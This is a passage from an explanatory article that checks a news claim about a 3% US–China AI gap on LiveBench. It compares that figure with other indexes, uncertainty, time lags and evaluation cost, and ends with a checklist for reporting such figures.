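So the 3% is correct for two models on one benchmark. The same story also reports that only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, and includes Lea's warning that such rankings change. China Daily left out both points, though it quoted experts on China's weaknesses in reasoning, tool use and chips. Other outlets also stressed how much the US lead had shrunk. 14ymedio's *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE UU en IA* (2026) was a wire report of the same analysis with "drastically" in the headline.

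The claim of "the lowest on record" is harder to defend. China Daily's article also quotes a lower figure, Stanford's 2.7% for March 2026. Stanford uses a different scale, so the claim can only apply to Bloomberg's own series. Even within that series, the figures may not be comparable, because the 15% from early 2026 and the 3% from October probably come from different LiveBench question sets.

The figure also lacks an uncertainty range. If LiveBench had 1,000 equally weighted questions and the two models' errors were independent, the 2.3-point difference would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. DeepSeek could then be anywhere from a point ahead to almost six points behind. (Both models answer the same questions, which usually makes the true uncertainty somewhat smaller.)

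Comparing the result with other tests reveals more. The November figures in the last row are from Faisal (2026), *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic*.

| Test | Leader | Follower | Score gap | Gap in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, early October | Anthropic's best model, 83.4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 81.1 | 2.3 points | 3% |
| Vals Index, 6 October | Gemini 4 Argon, 68.9 | Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, 55.2 | 13.7 points | 20% |
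| LiveBench 2.0, November | Gemini 4 Neon, 87.4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 70.3 | 17.1 points | 20% |

The Vals Index tests work in fields such as finance and software. In the week of Bloomberg's report, it showed a gap between the best US and Chinese models almost seven times as large as the gap on LiveBench. A month later, the LiveBench gap had grown to about the same size. Part of that increase comes from new American models, such as Gemini 4 Neon, which Google launched on 18 November. But DeepSeek's score also fell by almost 11 points, which a rival's release can't cause. Five of the seven parts of the new version, LiveBench 2.0, consist of agent tasks, so it probably exposed a weakness that the old version barely tested.

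A time lag is harder to work out than a score gap because it requires the date when a US model first scored 81.1 on the same questions. AnotherWrapper's *LiveBench Leaderboard* (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 78.3% in August, and The Aggregate Digest (2026) listed it as the new leader on the ECI on 16 June. If the 78.3% comes from the question set that Bloomberg used, and no US model had done better by mid-June, then US models reached DeepSeek's level only after that. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash around 10 September, so its lag would be under three months.

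AnotherWrapper's list also ranks OpenAI's o3-mini first, with 84.6%. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, so date matching on this list would put DeepSeek more than 19 months behind. The list almost certainly mixes scores from different question sets, so a lag of under three months on LiveBench is possible, but the public data can't confirm it.

DeepSeek is clearly ahead on cost. Daily News' *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash Added to LiveBench Leaderboard* reports that the model performed on par with leading models and cost less than a tenth as much to evaluate. If prices fall tenfold a year, that is a lead of at least 12 months. But DeepSeek charges twice as much at peak hours, so if the evaluator ran the tests off-peak, the advantage at peak hours could be nearer fivefold. The advantage also depends on which leading model is used for comparison. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tied at 84.9% on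 LiveBench 2.0, but Fable cost $9.85 for each successful task and Astra cost $1.94. A model that cost a tenth as much as Fable would cost about half as much as Astra.

A fair version of China Daily's sentence would say that in early October DeepSeek's best model scored 2.3 points below Anthropic's on LiveBench and cost much less, but that Chinese models trailed by far more on at least one other index.

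### A checklist and a model sentence

Most of the audit was spent looking for details that one more sentence could have supplied. Academic papers often omit such details too. Gringras and Salahshoor examined thousands of papers that test language models and found that only 18.4% of those with full text available said when the tests were run. The median paper tested a model 10.45 ECI points below the best one available at the time, or about nine months behind at 14 points a year. Among papers that gave the date, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for authors, but note that it can show only what authors disclosed, not whether the results are right.

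A reader of a news story can get most of the benefit from eight questions.

1. Who first published the figure, and what do they gain from it?
2. Which models stand for the leader and the follower, and did either side have a better one on that date?
3. Which test or index is it, and which version?
4. Is the gap in points, percent, months or dollars?
5. Do the dates refer to announcements, releases or downloadable weights?
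6. Did both models run under the same conditions, and who ran them?
7. How wide is the uncertainty range, and does it cover the choice of tests?
8. Does another index give a similar answer?

If readers can't answer the third and fourth questions from a story, its figure is close to meaningless, because they can't compare it with anything else.

A writer can answer most of these questions in one sentence. For Kimi K2.6, it might read: "In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI (uncertainty interval 148.4 to 159.3), 6.1 points below the best closed model when K2.6 was released on 20 April 2026, and public closed models had first passed that score five months earlier."
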